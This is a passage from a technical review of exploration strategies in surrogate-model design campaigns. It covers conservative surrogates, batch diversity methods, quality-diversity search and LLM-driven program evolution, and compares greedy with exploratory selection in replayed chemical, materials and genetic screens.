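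If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, the lowest possible total regret after n tests grows as 8 ln n, and a learner achieves it by testing option 2 about 8 ln n times. An optimistic learner with a bonus of √(2 ln n) standard errors stops testing option 2 after about 2 ln n tests, because by then option 2 clearly cannot be the best. It gets the rest of the information from option 3, and its total regret grows as about 150 ln n. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that other choices of options make the ratio of the optimistic learner's regret to the lowest possible regret arbitrarily large, and that Thompson sampling has the same weakness.

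Their result is about total regret over a very long run. A campaign that needs only one good design would lose almost nothing by settling for option 3, though the underlying problem can still affect it. Expected improvement also ignores what a test would reveal about other designs, because it is the best choice only if the next measurement is the last. A chemist might remove one group from a good molecule to learn what that group contributes, expecting a worse result. All of these rules would give that experiment a low score.

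Lattimore and Szepesvári's strategy first makes rough estimates of every option's value. It then calculates which set of measurements would settle which option is best while losing the least reward, and falls back on an ordinary optimistic rule if the estimates prove wrong. They call it "extraordinarily naive" and leave a practical version to later work.

### Lowering predictions on purpose

Some surrogates are designed to have false lows. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, wanted a surrogate that would not mislead an optimizer when nobody can measure its proposals. Their method, COMs, trains a neural network to minimise

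½ · (mean squared error on the data) + α · (mean prediction for the optimizer's designs − mean prediction for the data).

The method finds the optimizer's designs by starting from designs in the data and taking 50 small steps, each in the direction that raises the current prediction fastest. Training then lowers the predictions wherever these steps end and raises them on the measured designs to compensate. After training, the team again takes 50 steps, starting from the best measured design, so that the search stays within the region where training has made the surrogate conservative.

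Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions about the network and the true function, a large enough α makes the predictions for the optimizer's designs no higher than the true values on average. They also warn that if α is too large, the optimizer cannot leave the data.

COMs was tested on seven tasks, including the design of proteins, superconductors and robot bodies. Each method proposed 128 designs per task and was scored on the best one. COMs and one rival were each among the best methods on four tasks, but COMs had the highest average score, 0.985 against 0.852 for the next best. Ordinary training followed by the same kind of search scored 0.750.

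A short proof shows why caution suits a single round. Suppose again that every true value f is within b of its prediction f̂, but the team now picks the design with the highest lower limit, f̂ − b. Then

f(pick) ≥ f̂(pick) − b(pick) ≥ f̂(best) − b(best) ≥ f(best) − 2b(best).

With a conservative surrogate, regret is at most twice the uncertainty about the best design, however uncertain the surrogate is about the others. This is a good guarantee if the data already cover some excellent designs. Under optimism, regret is at most twice the uncertainty about the chosen design, which could be very large if the team has to choose once and cannot test.

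The advantage reverses over many rounds. Measuring the chosen design reduces uncertainty about that design, so the optimistic limit shrinks. The measurement reduces uncertainty about the best design only if the surrogate generalises from the chosen design to the best one, so the cautious limit may never improve.

### Conservatism over several rounds

The six-design campaign shows how the damage happens. Suppose the team raises or lowers the prediction for every untested design by the same amount, but keeps the original rule of stopping when no score beats the incumbent.

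| Adjustment | Designs tested | Final design | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | A | A | 4 |
| −1 | A, B | B | 3 |
| 0 | A, B, C, F | F | 2 |
| +2 | A, B, C, F | F | 2 |
| +3.5 | All six | D | 0 |

With a reduction of 2, the team tests A and measures 5. B's score is also 5, so the team stops, although B, F and D are all better than A.

An equal reduction affects only when the team stops. If the team had to spend its whole budget, it would test the designs in the same order as before. COMs is different because its reductions are unequal. Suppose the surrogate could set each prediction separately, and let d be a design's share of the data and m its share of the optimizer's designs. For a measured design with value y, the formula above is smallest when the prediction is

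y − α(m/d − 1).

For an unmeasured design that the optimizer reaches, d is zero and the formula doesn't limit how far the prediction falls, though in practice the network's tendency to give similar designs similar predictions does. The reduction therefore depends on how attractive the design looked to the optimizer, not on evidence that it is bad. If the team retrained in the same way after each round, it would keep lowering the predictions for the designs it was about to try.

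Such a campaign could still make progress, because each new measurement extends the data a little and the next search can start from there. But it would probably struggle to cross a stretch of poor designs to reach a better region. This is an inference from how the method works, since Trabucco and colleagues tested only single rounds.

### A related problem in reinforcement learning

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied cautious agents, such as simulated robots, that learn first from a fixed set of records and then from data they collect by acting. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an earlier method that inspired COMs, makes agents cautious by lowering the predicted rewards of actions missing from the records. Agents trained with CQL often got worse when they began to act, and spent many trials recovering what they had already learned.

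The cause differs slightly from that in a design campaign, where an underestimate usually keeps a good design from being tested. Here, an underestimate makes the agent switch from a familiar good action to a bad one. Suppose a good action is worth 10, but CQL predicts only 2. The agent tries a poor action worth 5 and switches to it because 5 is more than 2.

Cal-QL prevents this by setting a floor. It stops pushing a prediction down once it reaches the value achieved by whoever or whatever produced the records. If that value is 8, the good action stays at about 8 or above and the poor one no longer looks better. Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on up to 11 tasks, with scores out of 100 and regret from 0 to 1:

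| Method | Average score before acting | Average score after | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL, another method that starts from records | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| O3F, which explores optimistically | 44 | 45 | 0.54 |

Cal-QL's advantage over CQL was greatest when the records covered a narrow range of behaviour. In a test with varied records, the two performed about equally well, because CQL's predictions were already on the right scale.

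Nakamoto and colleagues explain the results by splitting regret into two parts: the best achievable value minus the highest prediction, and the highest prediction minus the value the agent gets. Caution keeps the second part small but can make the first large, and the floor limits how large the first can get.

This supports the view that too much caution early on does harm later, but it does not show that a floor on predictions would get a neglected design tested. If a team kept D's prediction from falling below the average measured value, D would still rank below the incumbent and go untested. O3F's poor results show that adding optimism does not guarantee better learning.

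### Conservative when deploying, optimistic when measuring

One way to resolve the conflict is to use a different rule for each decision. The team would choose what to measure by the highest plausible value, and what to put into use by the lowest. Suppose measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and the team has two candidates:

| Design | Measurements | Average | Average minus two standard errors | Average plus two standard errors |
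|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Y | 10 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |

The team would measure X again, because it might be much better than Y. If the team had to stop now, it would deploy Y, accepting a slightly lower average in exchange for a smaller risk of disappointment.

Ma and Zhao prove that if a team bases its final conclusions only on real measurements, with suitable confidence intervals, those conclusions are correct with high probability however the team chose what to measure. This supports separating the decision about what to measure from the decision about what to conclude. A bad surrogate can waste measurements, but a bad design is still unlikely to pass. The guarantee also holds when the team chooses measurements optimistically, but it does not show that optimism is the best way to choose them.

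They also show that a conservative surrogate can offer a guarantee when a team deploys a design without measuring it. Suppose a surrogate overpredicts by more than τ for at most a fraction p of candidates. If the team picks from N candidates, the chosen design's true value is at least its prediction minus τ, with probability at least 1 − Np. For 1,000 candidates and a p of one in 10,000, this lower bound is 90%. But if values cannot be negative, a surrogate that predicts zero for every design also meets the condition, so the guarantee does not help the team find a good design.

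A surrogate like COMs cannot easily serve both purposes, because its predictions already include the reductions and it has no separate measure of uncertainty. The team would need an ordinary surrogate for choosing measurements. Both rules would still depend on the uncertainty estimates. With an estimated standard deviation of 1, D has an upper value of 6 and a lower value of 2, so the team would neither measure nor deploy it.

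The separation also depends on a bad measurement wasting only time and money. Trabucco and colleagues developed COMs partly for problems such as aircraft design, where testing new designs can be dangerous. A lender cannot separate the two decisions, because the only way to measure whether an applicant will repay is to make the loan.

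## Does forcing variety among tested designs prevent premature convergence?

The selection rules described so far choose one design at a time. Many teams instead test a batch of designs in parallel and have to choose the whole batch before they see any results. The simplest way is to take the designs with the highest scores, but these are often near-copies of one another, because a surrogate gives similar designs similar predictions. If it overrates one, it probably overrates the others for the same reason.

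Suppose each design in a batch of ten has a 20% chance of beating the incumbent. If the ten succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If they are so alike that they all succeed or all fail, the chance is only 20%, and the team learns little more from ten measurements than it would from one.

Three untested designs show the problem on a smaller scale:

| Design | Predicted value | True value | Relation to P |
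|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8.0 | 5 | – |
| Q | 7.9 | 5 | Near-copy |
| R | 6.5 | 7 | Very different |

A team that can test two designs and chooses them by their predictions tests P and Q, and both measure 5. If it had reserved one test for a different kind of design, it would have found R.

### Filling a batch with different designs

Ideally, the team would choose each design in the batch as if it already knew the results of the earlier picks. It doesn't know them, so it would have to average over every result they might give and every choice that might follow. González, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization*, point out that this calculation is impractical even for small batches. Their shortcut relies on the fact that a measurement mostly changes the scores of nearby designs:

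1. The team picks the design with the highest score.
2. It multiplies the score of every other design by a penalty between 0 and 1, which is smallest close to the pick.
3. It picks the design with the highest penalised score, adds a penalty around that one too, and repeats until the batch is full.

The width of the penalised zone comes from a Lipschitz limit, L, on how fast values change with distance. If the best value anywhere is M, a design worth f must be at least (M − f)/L away from the best one. The team hasn't measured f yet, so it uses the surrogate's prediction μ and standard deviation s for the pick. The penalty at a given distance is the probability that a design there lies outside the zone:

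Φ((L · distance − (M − μ))/s).

Suppose M is 9, L is 2, and the surrogate gives P a standard deviation of 1. If Q is 0.1 units from P, its penalty is 0.21, which cuts its score from 7.9 to 1.7. If R is 2 units away, its penalty is almost exactly 1 and its score stays at 6.5, so R gets the second slot.

The team has to estimate both M and L. González and colleagues use the highest prediction or the best measurement for M, and the steepest slope of the surrogate's predictions for L. If the surrogate is smoother than the true function, L will be too small and the zone too wide, which may keep a very good design close to a mediocre pick out of the batch.

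A second method scores whole sets of designs with a determinant. Give each design a quality q, such as its prediction, and each pair a similarity r between 0 and 1. For two designs, form the matrix with first row (q₁², r·q₁q₂) and second row (r·q₁q₂, q₂²). Its determinant is

q₁² · q₂² − (r·q₁q₂)² = q₁²q₂²(1 − r²).

This is large when both designs are good and falls to zero when they are identical. If the similarity is 0.95 between P and Q and 0.2 for the other two pairs, the results are:

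| Pair | q₁²q₂² | 1 − r² | Determinant | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 3,994 | 0.0975 | 389 | 7% |
| P and R | 2,704 | 0.96 | 2,596 | 47% |
| Q and R | 2,637 | 0.96 | 2,531 | 46% |

The team can take the set with the largest determinant, or draw a set at random using these shares as probabilities. The random rule is a determinantal point process. *Batched Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization via Determinantal Point Processes* (2016) tests both versions, filling the first slot with an ordinary acquisition rule and the rest from a region of promising designs. The random version did particularly well in its experiments.

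Nava, Mutný and Krause (2021), in *Diversified Sampling for Batched Bayesian Optimization with Determinantal Point Processes*, use a determinant that also takes account of measurement noise. For two designs with the same standard deviation s, correlation ρ and noise σ, it equals

(1 + s²/σ²)² − (ρs²/σ²)².

If s is ten times σ, two designs with a correlation of 0.95 get a determinant of 1,176, compared with 10,201 for two unrelated designs. If s equals σ, the figures are 3.1 and 4. The rule therefore penalizes near-copies heavily when measurements are precise and only slightly when they are noisy. That makes sense, because repeating a noisy measurement provides new information. Half the logarithm of this determinant is the information that the batch would provide about the true values.

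Thompson sampling is a third method, in which the team makes a separate random draw from the surrogate for each slot. In the six-design campaign, when D's standard deviation was 3, D beat the incumbent in 16% of draws. Ignoring E, a batch of ten would therefore have an 82% chance of including D.

In the same example, the incumbent would fill more than eight of the ten slots on average, even though the team has already measured it, because the draws are independent and nothing discourages repeats. Nava and colleagues correct this by multiplying each batch's probability under Thompson sampling by the batch's determinant. They prove a tighter regret bound for the combined rule than for independent draws, and the combined rule beat standard batch methods in their experiments. Another common remedy is to pretend, after each pick, that the measurement came back exactly as predicted. This leaves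 the predictions unchanged but lowers the uncertainty around the pick, so a rule that favours uncertainty chooses the next design from elsewhere.

All these methods keep designs that share an overestimate from filling the batch, but they do much less for underestimated designs. Penalties and determinants lower the scores of redundant designs without raising those of neglected ones. Suppose the three-design example also included D, with a quality of 4 and a similarity of 0.2 to P. The determinant for P and D would be 983. That is higher than for P and its near-copy Q, but much lower than for P and R, so D would get a slot only if the batch had room left after the better-looking alternatives. Thompson sampling can select D sooner, but only if the surrogate's estimate for D is uncertain enough. If D's standard deviation were 1, the chance of including it in a batch of ten would fall from 82%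 to about 1%.

The surrogate usually supplies the similarities between designs as well as the predictions. If it wrongly treats a very good design as very similar to a poor one, it gives the good design a low prediction and also marks it as redundant.

### The best design of each kind

Quality-diversity search gives up the single ranking. The team divides the possible designs into cells according to features it considers important, and looks for the best design in each cell. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced the best-known version, MAP-Elites. For a robot, the objective could be speed and the features could be height and weight, so that a tall, light robot competes only with other tall, light robots. The search goes as follows:

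1. The program generates some random designs, measures their performance and features, and puts each in its cell. If several fall in the same cell, it keeps the best.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the design there, or combines it with a design from another cell.
3. It measures the new design and finds which cell it belongs to.
4. If that cell is empty or holds a worse design, the new design takes the place. Otherwise the program discards it.
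5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

A mediocre design can stay in the archive (the set of stored designs) and produce offspring for the whole search, as long as no better design appears in its cell.

Forcing variety can help even a team that wants only one design. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The features were how much wiring a network used and how far it divided into separate modules. They compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary search that selected only for performance, an earlier quality-diversity method and random sampling, giving each method 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better single networks than any of the others, including the performance-only search.

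Mouret and Clune think this is because the task is deceptive, meaning that the route to the best networks passes through worse ones, which a performance-only search discards. When they traced the ancestry of four of the final networks, the lines of descent crossed many regions of the map. They describe these data as preliminary.

Another of their examples involves a blind spot of the generator. In earlier work on simulated soft robots, the search rarely used one of the four available materials, a stiff, bonelike one, whatever settings the researchers tried. Rewarding its use directly might have led to robots with too much of it. Mouret and Clune instead made the amount of bone a feature, so the search had to look for the fastest robot at every level of bone.

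### When a false low has to win only its own cell

MAP-Elites measures every design it generates. A team that cannot afford this can apply the same rule to a surrogate's predictions. Suppose the six designs of the earlier campaign differ in size and stiffness, and the team sorts them into four cells. The predicted values are in brackets:

| | Stiff | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | A (8), B (7) | C (6.5), F (6.2) |
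| **Large** | E (5) | D (4) |

With four slots, a team that picks the designs with the highest predictions tests A, B, C and F. The best of these is F, worth 7. A team that picks the design with the highest prediction in each cell tests A, C, E and D, and finds D, worth 9. D has the lowest prediction of all, but it is tested because it is the only design in its cell.

The result depends on where the cell boundaries fall. If D had shared a cell with E, the team would have tested E first and measured 3. D's prediction of 4 would then have been higher than the best value in the cell, so the team would have tested D next. If D had shared a cell with A and B, the team would have measured A at 5 and B at 6, both above D's prediction, and D would have stayed untested, as in the original campaign.

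Dividing the designs into cells therefore lowers the value that a prediction has to beat, from the best measurement anywhere to the best in the same cell. A very good design can still be missed, but only if the surrogate underestimates it by at least the difference between its true value and the best measured value in its cell. Underestimates are most likely to go undetected in cells that already contain a good design, where a smaller error is enough to hide a better one.

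### Surrogate-assisted illumination

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018), in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, built a complete method on this idea. One earlier MAP-Elites search, for ways a six-legged robot could walk, had needed twenty million evaluations, which would be impossible if each took hours. Their method, SAIL, uses the surrogate for nearly all of them:

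1. The team measures a starting set spread evenly over the design space and fits a Gaussian process.
2. It runs MAP-Elites on the surrogate alone, with the prediction plus an uncertainty bonus as the score. This fills every reachable cell with its most promising candidate, at little cost.
3. It picks a few cells, spread evenly over the grid, and measures the candidates in them.
4. It refits the surrogate and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
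5. It runs MAP-Elites once more without the bonus, to produce the surrogate's best guess for each cell.

Gaier and colleagues chose the uncertainty bonus over expected improvement because expected improvement compares every candidate with the best design found anywhere. In a cell of generally weaker designs, almost no candidate would have a chance of beating that design, so expected improvement would be close to zero throughout the cell.

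SAIL was tested on the cross-section of a wing, with ten adjustable parameters. The goal was to reduce drag without losing lift or changing the area. The features were the height of the wing's highest point and its position along the wing, which gave 577 cells that a design could occupy. With 1,000 simulations, SAIL produced better designs across the map than MAP-Elites did with 100,000. Its designs were comparable to those of a standard optimizer that used 1,000 simulations for each cell. For 90% of SAIL's final designs, the predicted drag was within 5% of the simulated value.

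That last figure has the weakness discussed earlier, because the team checked the surrogate on designs that the surrogate itself had chosen. Gaier and colleagues also ran a stricter check, measuring the surrogate's error on the best designs that the separate optimizer had found in every cell. Any false lows among those designs would add to this error. They compared sampling evenly over the parameters with three versions of SAIL, which chose measurements using a score based on the prediction alone, the uncertainty alone, or both. All three versions gave a smaller error than even sampling, and the version that used both was about ten times as accurate.

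The version that used only predictions had no optimism and chose greedily within each cell, yet it led to a better surrogate for the best designs than sampling the parameters evenly did. Some of SAIL's benefit therefore seems to come from the cells themselves. The thousand simulations amount to fewer than two per cell, so the surrogate must also have generalised well between cells. This was a smooth, simulated problem with well-chosen parameters, and a rougher problem might need many more tests per cell.

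SAIL also has to assign each design to a cell before anyone measures it. That is easy when the cells are based on a wing's height, but harder when they are based on a feature such as how a robot moves. The team would then have to predict the features as well, and a bad prediction could put a design in the wrong cell, where it would be rejected if that cell already held a better one.

### Sampling in proportion to predicted value

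A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, produces varied designs without using fixed cells. It builds each design in steps, for example by adding one atom at a time to a molecule. Training adjusts the steps until the chance of producing each finished design is proportional to a reward, which could be the surrogate's prediction. Its samples therefore spread over all the reward's peaks instead of concentrating on the highest one, as an optimizer's would.

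Given the six designs' original predictions, which add up to 36.7, a GFlowNet would produce A 22% of the time and D 11%. Although D has the lowest prediction, four draws would have a 37% chance of including it. A design with a falsely low prediction is drawn less often than it would be with an accurate one, but it can still be drawn unless its predicted reward is zero.

In a large library, sampling designs in proportion to their predictions can select mostly designs with low predictions. Suppose 100 of 25,000 candidates have a prediction of 8 and the rest have a prediction of 2. Fewer than 2% of the draws would go to the top hundred. Using the fourth power of the prediction as the reward would raise that share to about half. But a design with a prediction of 4 would then be only a sixteenth as likely to be drawn as one with a prediction of 8, instead of half as likely. Making the reward favour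 high predictions more strongly brings the method closer to greedy selection.

A team can also choose a reward that doesn't depend on predicted value. In *Why Pool When You Can Flow?*, Zhang, Pandey and Cherkasov (2025) trained a surrogate to predict whether a molecule would bind to JAK2, a protein involved in some blood disorders. They rewarded a GFlowNet for proposing molecules on which versions of the surrogate disagreed, and multiplied that disagreement by several measures of whether the molecule would make a plausible drug. The usual approach, which scores every molecule in the library for disagreement, reached a peak F1 score of 0.32 after 12.2 million surrogate evaluations. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed binders and false alarms.) The GFlowNet reached 0.30 after 1.74 million, and its molecules were more varied in structure.

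This experiment measured how well the classifier learned, so it doesn't show that the method finds better molecules. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a poor surrogate gives the GFlowNet a misleading reward and keeps it away from informative regions. A generator can therefore produce varied designs and still avoid a region because of the surrogate's errors, as an optimizer would.

### Archives and islands in program search

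Much recent work on variety comes from searches in which a language model writes the candidates. The system takes an existing program, prompts the model to change it, runs the new version and stores it if it scores well. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) describes a typical design, used to improve algorithms for cosmology. The system keeps a MAP-Elites grid and divides the programs into islands, which are subpopulations that only occasionally exchange members. Each prompt includes the best program so far and some structurally different ones from the grid.

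These systems usually run every candidate instead of predicting its score with a surrogate. Their results are therefore much better evidence about what happens when a search loses variety than about false lows in a surrogate. One kind of false low can still occur, when a good new algorithm scores badly because nobody has tuned its settings. Li, Zang and Münchmeyer's system therefore tunes the new settings on a small budget before keeping or discarding a program.

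Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, tested two sources of variety by removing them one at a time. LEVI starts by asking a language model for a series of programs that each differ from the previous ones, and keeps them even if they score poorly. It then maintains an archive with cells based on the structure of the code and, for some problems, on how the program performs in different cases. One test problem was to order database transactions so that they finish sooner. The other, spot scheduling, was to decide when to run computing jobs on cheap servers that might become unavailable. Each version had three runs with the same small language model:

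| Version | Transaction ordering | Spot scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Without the varied starting programs | 62.8 | 42.3 |
| With weaker archive features | 68.0 | 45.2 |

Without the varied start, the search on spot scheduling hardly improved after its first 100 evaluations and ended near the score of the unoptimized program. That looks like premature convergence, which the varied start prevented. Better archive features helped on spot scheduling, where several kinds of algorithm were worth developing, but made almost no difference on transaction ordering, where every good program belonged to the same family.

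Variety alone did not explain the scores. Tanveer measured how much the final programs differed from one another. On both problems, the version without varied starting programs ended with the most variety, but its programs were poor. Ranking the versions by variety alone would have put this one first, even though it was the worst. The version with weaker features had the least variety, and the full system was in between.

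Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, studied where variety comes from. Their programs play Core War, a game in which each program tries to crash its opponents inside a simulated computer. The archive's features are how much of the memory a program touches and its length multiplied by its survival time. One version ran a single search with one language model. The other two versions split the same number of calls among four searches, using four copies of one model in one version and four different models in the other. After every round, each of the four searches sent its best program to the others.

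| Version | Share of cells filled |
|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% |
| Four different models | 80.6% |

Splitting the work among identical models did not widen the search. With different models, 42–48% of the programs each search received from the others landed in cells it had not filled itself, compared with 9–35% with identical models. The identical models behaved similarly, so they tended to fill the same cells.

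It is less clear whether the mixture also found better programs. When a model was part of the mixture, its best program beat or tied with more opponents from a separate human-written set, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The paper also contradicts itself on the total quality of the archives. A table puts the mixture ahead of the identical models, 45.9 to 29.9, while a figure caption puts the identical models ahead. All the evidence comes from one game.

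Islands seem to work better when each searches for something different. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes TopoFE, a system that searches for formulas to turn the columns of a data table into more useful inputs for a prediction model. TopoFE has five islands, each for one family of formulas, such as ratios, group averages or changes over time. When an island stops improving, the system picks another island whose formulas have helped the stalled one before and has a language model combine the two kinds.

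TopoFE had the highest accuracy on 15 of 19 classification data sets and the lowest error on nine of ten regression data sets. It beat LLM-FE, a similar evolutionary system without specialised islands, on all 29, although the margin on the classification sets ranged from 0.01 to 9.9 percentage points. Its formulas also overlapped less, with an average correlation of 0.26 on the classification sets, compared with 0.31 for LLM-FE. Because the two systems differ in several ways, Li and Ramakrishnan also tested ten versions of TopoFE with parts removed or changed. Merging the islands into a single pool reduced performance the most. Islands with randomly assigned formulas did worse than specialised islands that never exchanged anything.

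These results suggest that forced variety often prevents a search from stalling when there are better designs to find elsewhere. When there aren't, it may not affect the score, as seems to have happened with the code-editing agents that He and colleagues studied.

### Kinds of design that no cell reveals

An archive protects only the differences that its features record. If D's advantage came from its coating, a grid of size and stiffness could place it in a cell with dozens of ordinary designs and a strong champion. The team would see a full grid and conclude, wrongly, that it had tried everything. The weaker features in LEVI had a similar effect on spot scheduling, leaving most of the archive's programs in two families.

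Adding features makes such an oversight less likely, but the number of cells grows quickly. With five divisions per feature, two features give 25 cells and six give 15,625. LEVI limits this growth by fixing the number of cells at 50 and placing them where the starting programs fall. The cells are then less precise, and their positions depend on which starting programs the language model happened to write.

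An archive also can't store what the generator never produces. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no such design is possible or because the search failed to generate one. The team can at least see the empty cell, whereas an ordinary ranking wouldn't show the gap, but they still have to find out which explanation is correct.

Changing the model that generates the designs sometimes prevents premature convergence. In another of Tanveer's experiments, the task was to spread the parts of a large AI model evenly across processors. A search that used only a small language model stopped at a score of 57.2 in every run, with programs of identical structure. The full system sent about a tenth of the requests to a larger model, gave it good programs from well-separated cells, and asked for one outside their families. On the same budget, it reached an average of 63.9 and found families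 that the small model had never produced. On transaction ordering, however, the small model alone did slightly better, 67.4 to 64.7, because the search didn't need new families and the larger model's calls cost more.

### The price of variety

Tests used for variety can't be used to improve the leading design. Suppose a team can run 40 tests and has 20 cells, and the true values of the designs it tests in each cell have a standard deviation of 1. If the team runs all 40 tests in the cell with the highest surrogate rating, the best result will be about 2.2 above that cell's average. If it runs two tests in each cell, the best result from any one cell will be only about 0.6 above that cell's average.

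When all the cells have the same average, spreading the tests across them doesn't lower the expected best result, because the team still gets the best of 40 draws. When the surrogate ranks the right cell highest and the others are much worse, spreading the tests lowers the expected best result by about 1.6. If one other cell is much better than all the rest, spreading the tests helps only if that cell's average is more than about 1.6 higher than that of the cell the surrogate ranks highest.

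Tanveer mentions a related drawback of LEVI. It saves money by using cheap language models but may need more evaluations, which makes it less attractive when each one takes hours. Most of the systems in this section run in simulation or on a computer, where a wasted test is a small loss.

A team can run fewer tests in weak cells by spreading its tests in the first round and then concentrating on the cells that did best. But a cell with one excellent design and many poor ones may look bad after two tests. If the team then abandons the cell, it never finds the excellent design, this time because it underrated the whole cell.

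## Does exploration pay off in measured campaigns?

There are good theoretical reasons to explore, but every exploratory test is one the team cannot run on the design it expects to be best. Experiments have given mixed results on whether this tradeoff is worthwhile. In some, greedy selection found more good designs than any rule that used uncertainty. In others it stalled early, and in a few an exploratory rule did worse than random choice.

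Most of these experiments are replays. Researchers take designs whose values they already know, hide the values, and use each rule to choose which ones to reveal. The others are new campaigns that use a simulation instead of a laboratory. Both methods let researchers run every rule several times on the same problem, which few laboratories could do with real experiments.

### Greedy selection in large chemical libraries

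*Accelerating High-Throughput Virtual Screening Through Molecular Pool-Based Active Learning* (Graff, Shakhnovich and Coley, 2020) simulated campaigns on libraries in which every molecule already had a docking score, a computed estimate of how well it fits a protein. Each campaign started with a random batch, and the optimizer then chose five more batches of the same size. The paper measured what share of the library's best molecules each campaign found.

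The smallest library had 10,540 molecules, and each batch contained about 100. With a random forest (which averages many decision trees) as the surrogate model, greedy selection found 51.6% of the 100 best molecules. The optimistic rule, which adds an uncertainty bonus to each prediction, found about 43%, Thompson sampling about 27% and random choice 5.6%. Graff and colleagues attribute Thompson sampling's poor result to the forest's uncertainties, which were so large compared with the differences between its predictions that the random draws scrambled the ranking. Greedy selection also came first with a neural network, at 66.8%, while the weakest rule, expected improvement, found 56.0%.

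In the largest library, with 99.5 million molecules, the order of the rules reversed for the best surrogate, a neural network that processes each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. The next table shows how many of the 50,000 best molecules each rule found, averaged over three runs.

| Share of the library tested | Greedy | Prediction plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 67.1% | 75.5% |
| 2.4% | 87.9% | 94.8% |

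At the larger budget, greedy selection missed about 6,000 of the best molecules and the optimistic rule missed about 2,600. The optimistic rule's advantage did not appear consistently with other surrogates or libraries. It would also matter little to a chemist who wants a few hundred good molecules to test in the laboratory, since greedy selection found about 44,000.

The greedy campaigns spent the first sixth of each budget on random molecules, and that sample contributed much of their success. In a library of 2.1 million, the graph network trained on about 8,400 random molecules, and its first greedy batch raised the share of the top 1,000 found from 0.4% to 70.3%. Five greedy batches, with retraining after each, raised it to 97.7%. When the network instead chose all 42,000 molecules at once, without retraining, it found 94.9%. Retraining roughly halved the number of top molecules missed,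 from 51 to 23, but a surrogate trained on a good random sample had few large blind spots to begin with.

Graff and colleagues also tried a rule that stopped the greedy campaign once the average of its 1,000 best scores had nearly stopped rising. With the graph network, the campaign had found 88.7% of the top 1,000 when it stopped. With the random forest, a weaker surrogate, it ran longer but found only 75.8%.

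Later tests have not produced a clear winner either. Surana and colleagues demonstrated their ALF software with campaigns on proteins, small molecules and materials. Each campaign started with 5,000 labelled designs and added ten batches of 25, using a Gaussian process as the surrogate. Greedy selection, the optimistic rule, expected improvement and Thompson sampling all found better designs than random choice in all three fields. Surana and colleagues decline to rank the four because their curves overlap and each rule had only five runs. Differences would have been hard to see anyway, because the campaigns added only 5% to the starting data. When the software had to generate its own candidates, it also changed the best known designs in only one place, so no rule could move far from those designs.

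### Campaigns in which greedy selection stalled

Greedy selection got stuck in one of the three searches for oxygen carriers reported in *Material exploration through active learning* (Brorsson, Klein Moberg and colleagues, 2026). Oxygen carriers are solids that release oxygen in one reactor and take it up again in another. The measurements came from a machine-learned simulation. In the first two searches, the surrogate started with a tenth of a data set of about 2,000 compositions, and each selection rule had five runs.

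The first search was for materials suited to a process called dry reforming, and each material's score was the estimated probability that it was suitable. Greedy selection with a Gaussian process found many good materials quickly, but after 12 rounds it only repeated earlier proposals, most of them rich in lanthanum and iron. Thompson sampling with the same surrogate kept finding new materials, and their average score levelled off at about 0.035. A third rule always tested the materials with the most uncertain predictions. Its average score was much lower, but its best material in each round scored close to the other rules' best, so there were good materials in regions that greedy selection no longer sampled.

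Skipping every material already in the database would probably have avoided some of this stall, because the greedy rule would have had to choose materials further down its list. Less reliable predictions also helped, by accident. When the team replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that estimated its uncertainty by dropout, greedy selection explored more and kept finding new materials, with an average score of about 0.030.

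In the second search, for a process that separates oxygen from air, greedy selection came out slightly ahead of Thompson sampling. Neither found materials much better than those in the original data set, which contained 13 of the 20 best materials on Thompson sampling's final list. Brorsson and colleagues think the original data already covered the region with the best materials, which would leave nothing to find by exploring. In the third search, which started from about 1,000 random compositions and ran for 50 rounds, both rules improved greatly on the starting data. Thompson sampling's average rose fairly steadily, while the greedy average jumped at first and then showed no clear trend.

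None of this shows directly that the surrogate had rated the missed materials too low. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions*. They replayed eight genetic screens, experiments in which biologists alter genes singly or in combination and measure the effect on cells. Each screen had between 11,067 and 214,642 candidates, and the goal was to find as many of the top 5% (the "hits") as possible. On four of the screens, they compared greedy selection, which picks the candidates that the surrogate rates most likely to be hits, with their own method, TDAL, which adds a correction to the surrogate's estimate. A second network learns this correction during the campaign from the number of hits in each batch and how much the batch changed the surrogate's other predictions.

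| Screen | Greedy | Correction learned from current hits only | Full TDAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single genes, interferon gamma | 186 | 260 | 271 |
| Single genes, IL-2 | 254 | 361 | 367 |
| Triples of genes | 3,278 | 4,087 | 4,141 |
| Pairs of genes, Jurkat cells | 4,518 | 4,536 | 4,543 |

In the IL-2 screen, all five TDAL runs found the same 85 hits, and no greedy run found any of them. When TDAL chose these hits, it ranked them about 17th on average, but the surrogate's predictions at that moment ranked them about 9,780th. They were false lows with known true values, and most lasted past the halfway point of a campaign, when TDAL had typically found only 16 of the 85. They are also the most favourable cases for TDAL, because Zhang and colleagues selected hits that the greedy rule had missed.

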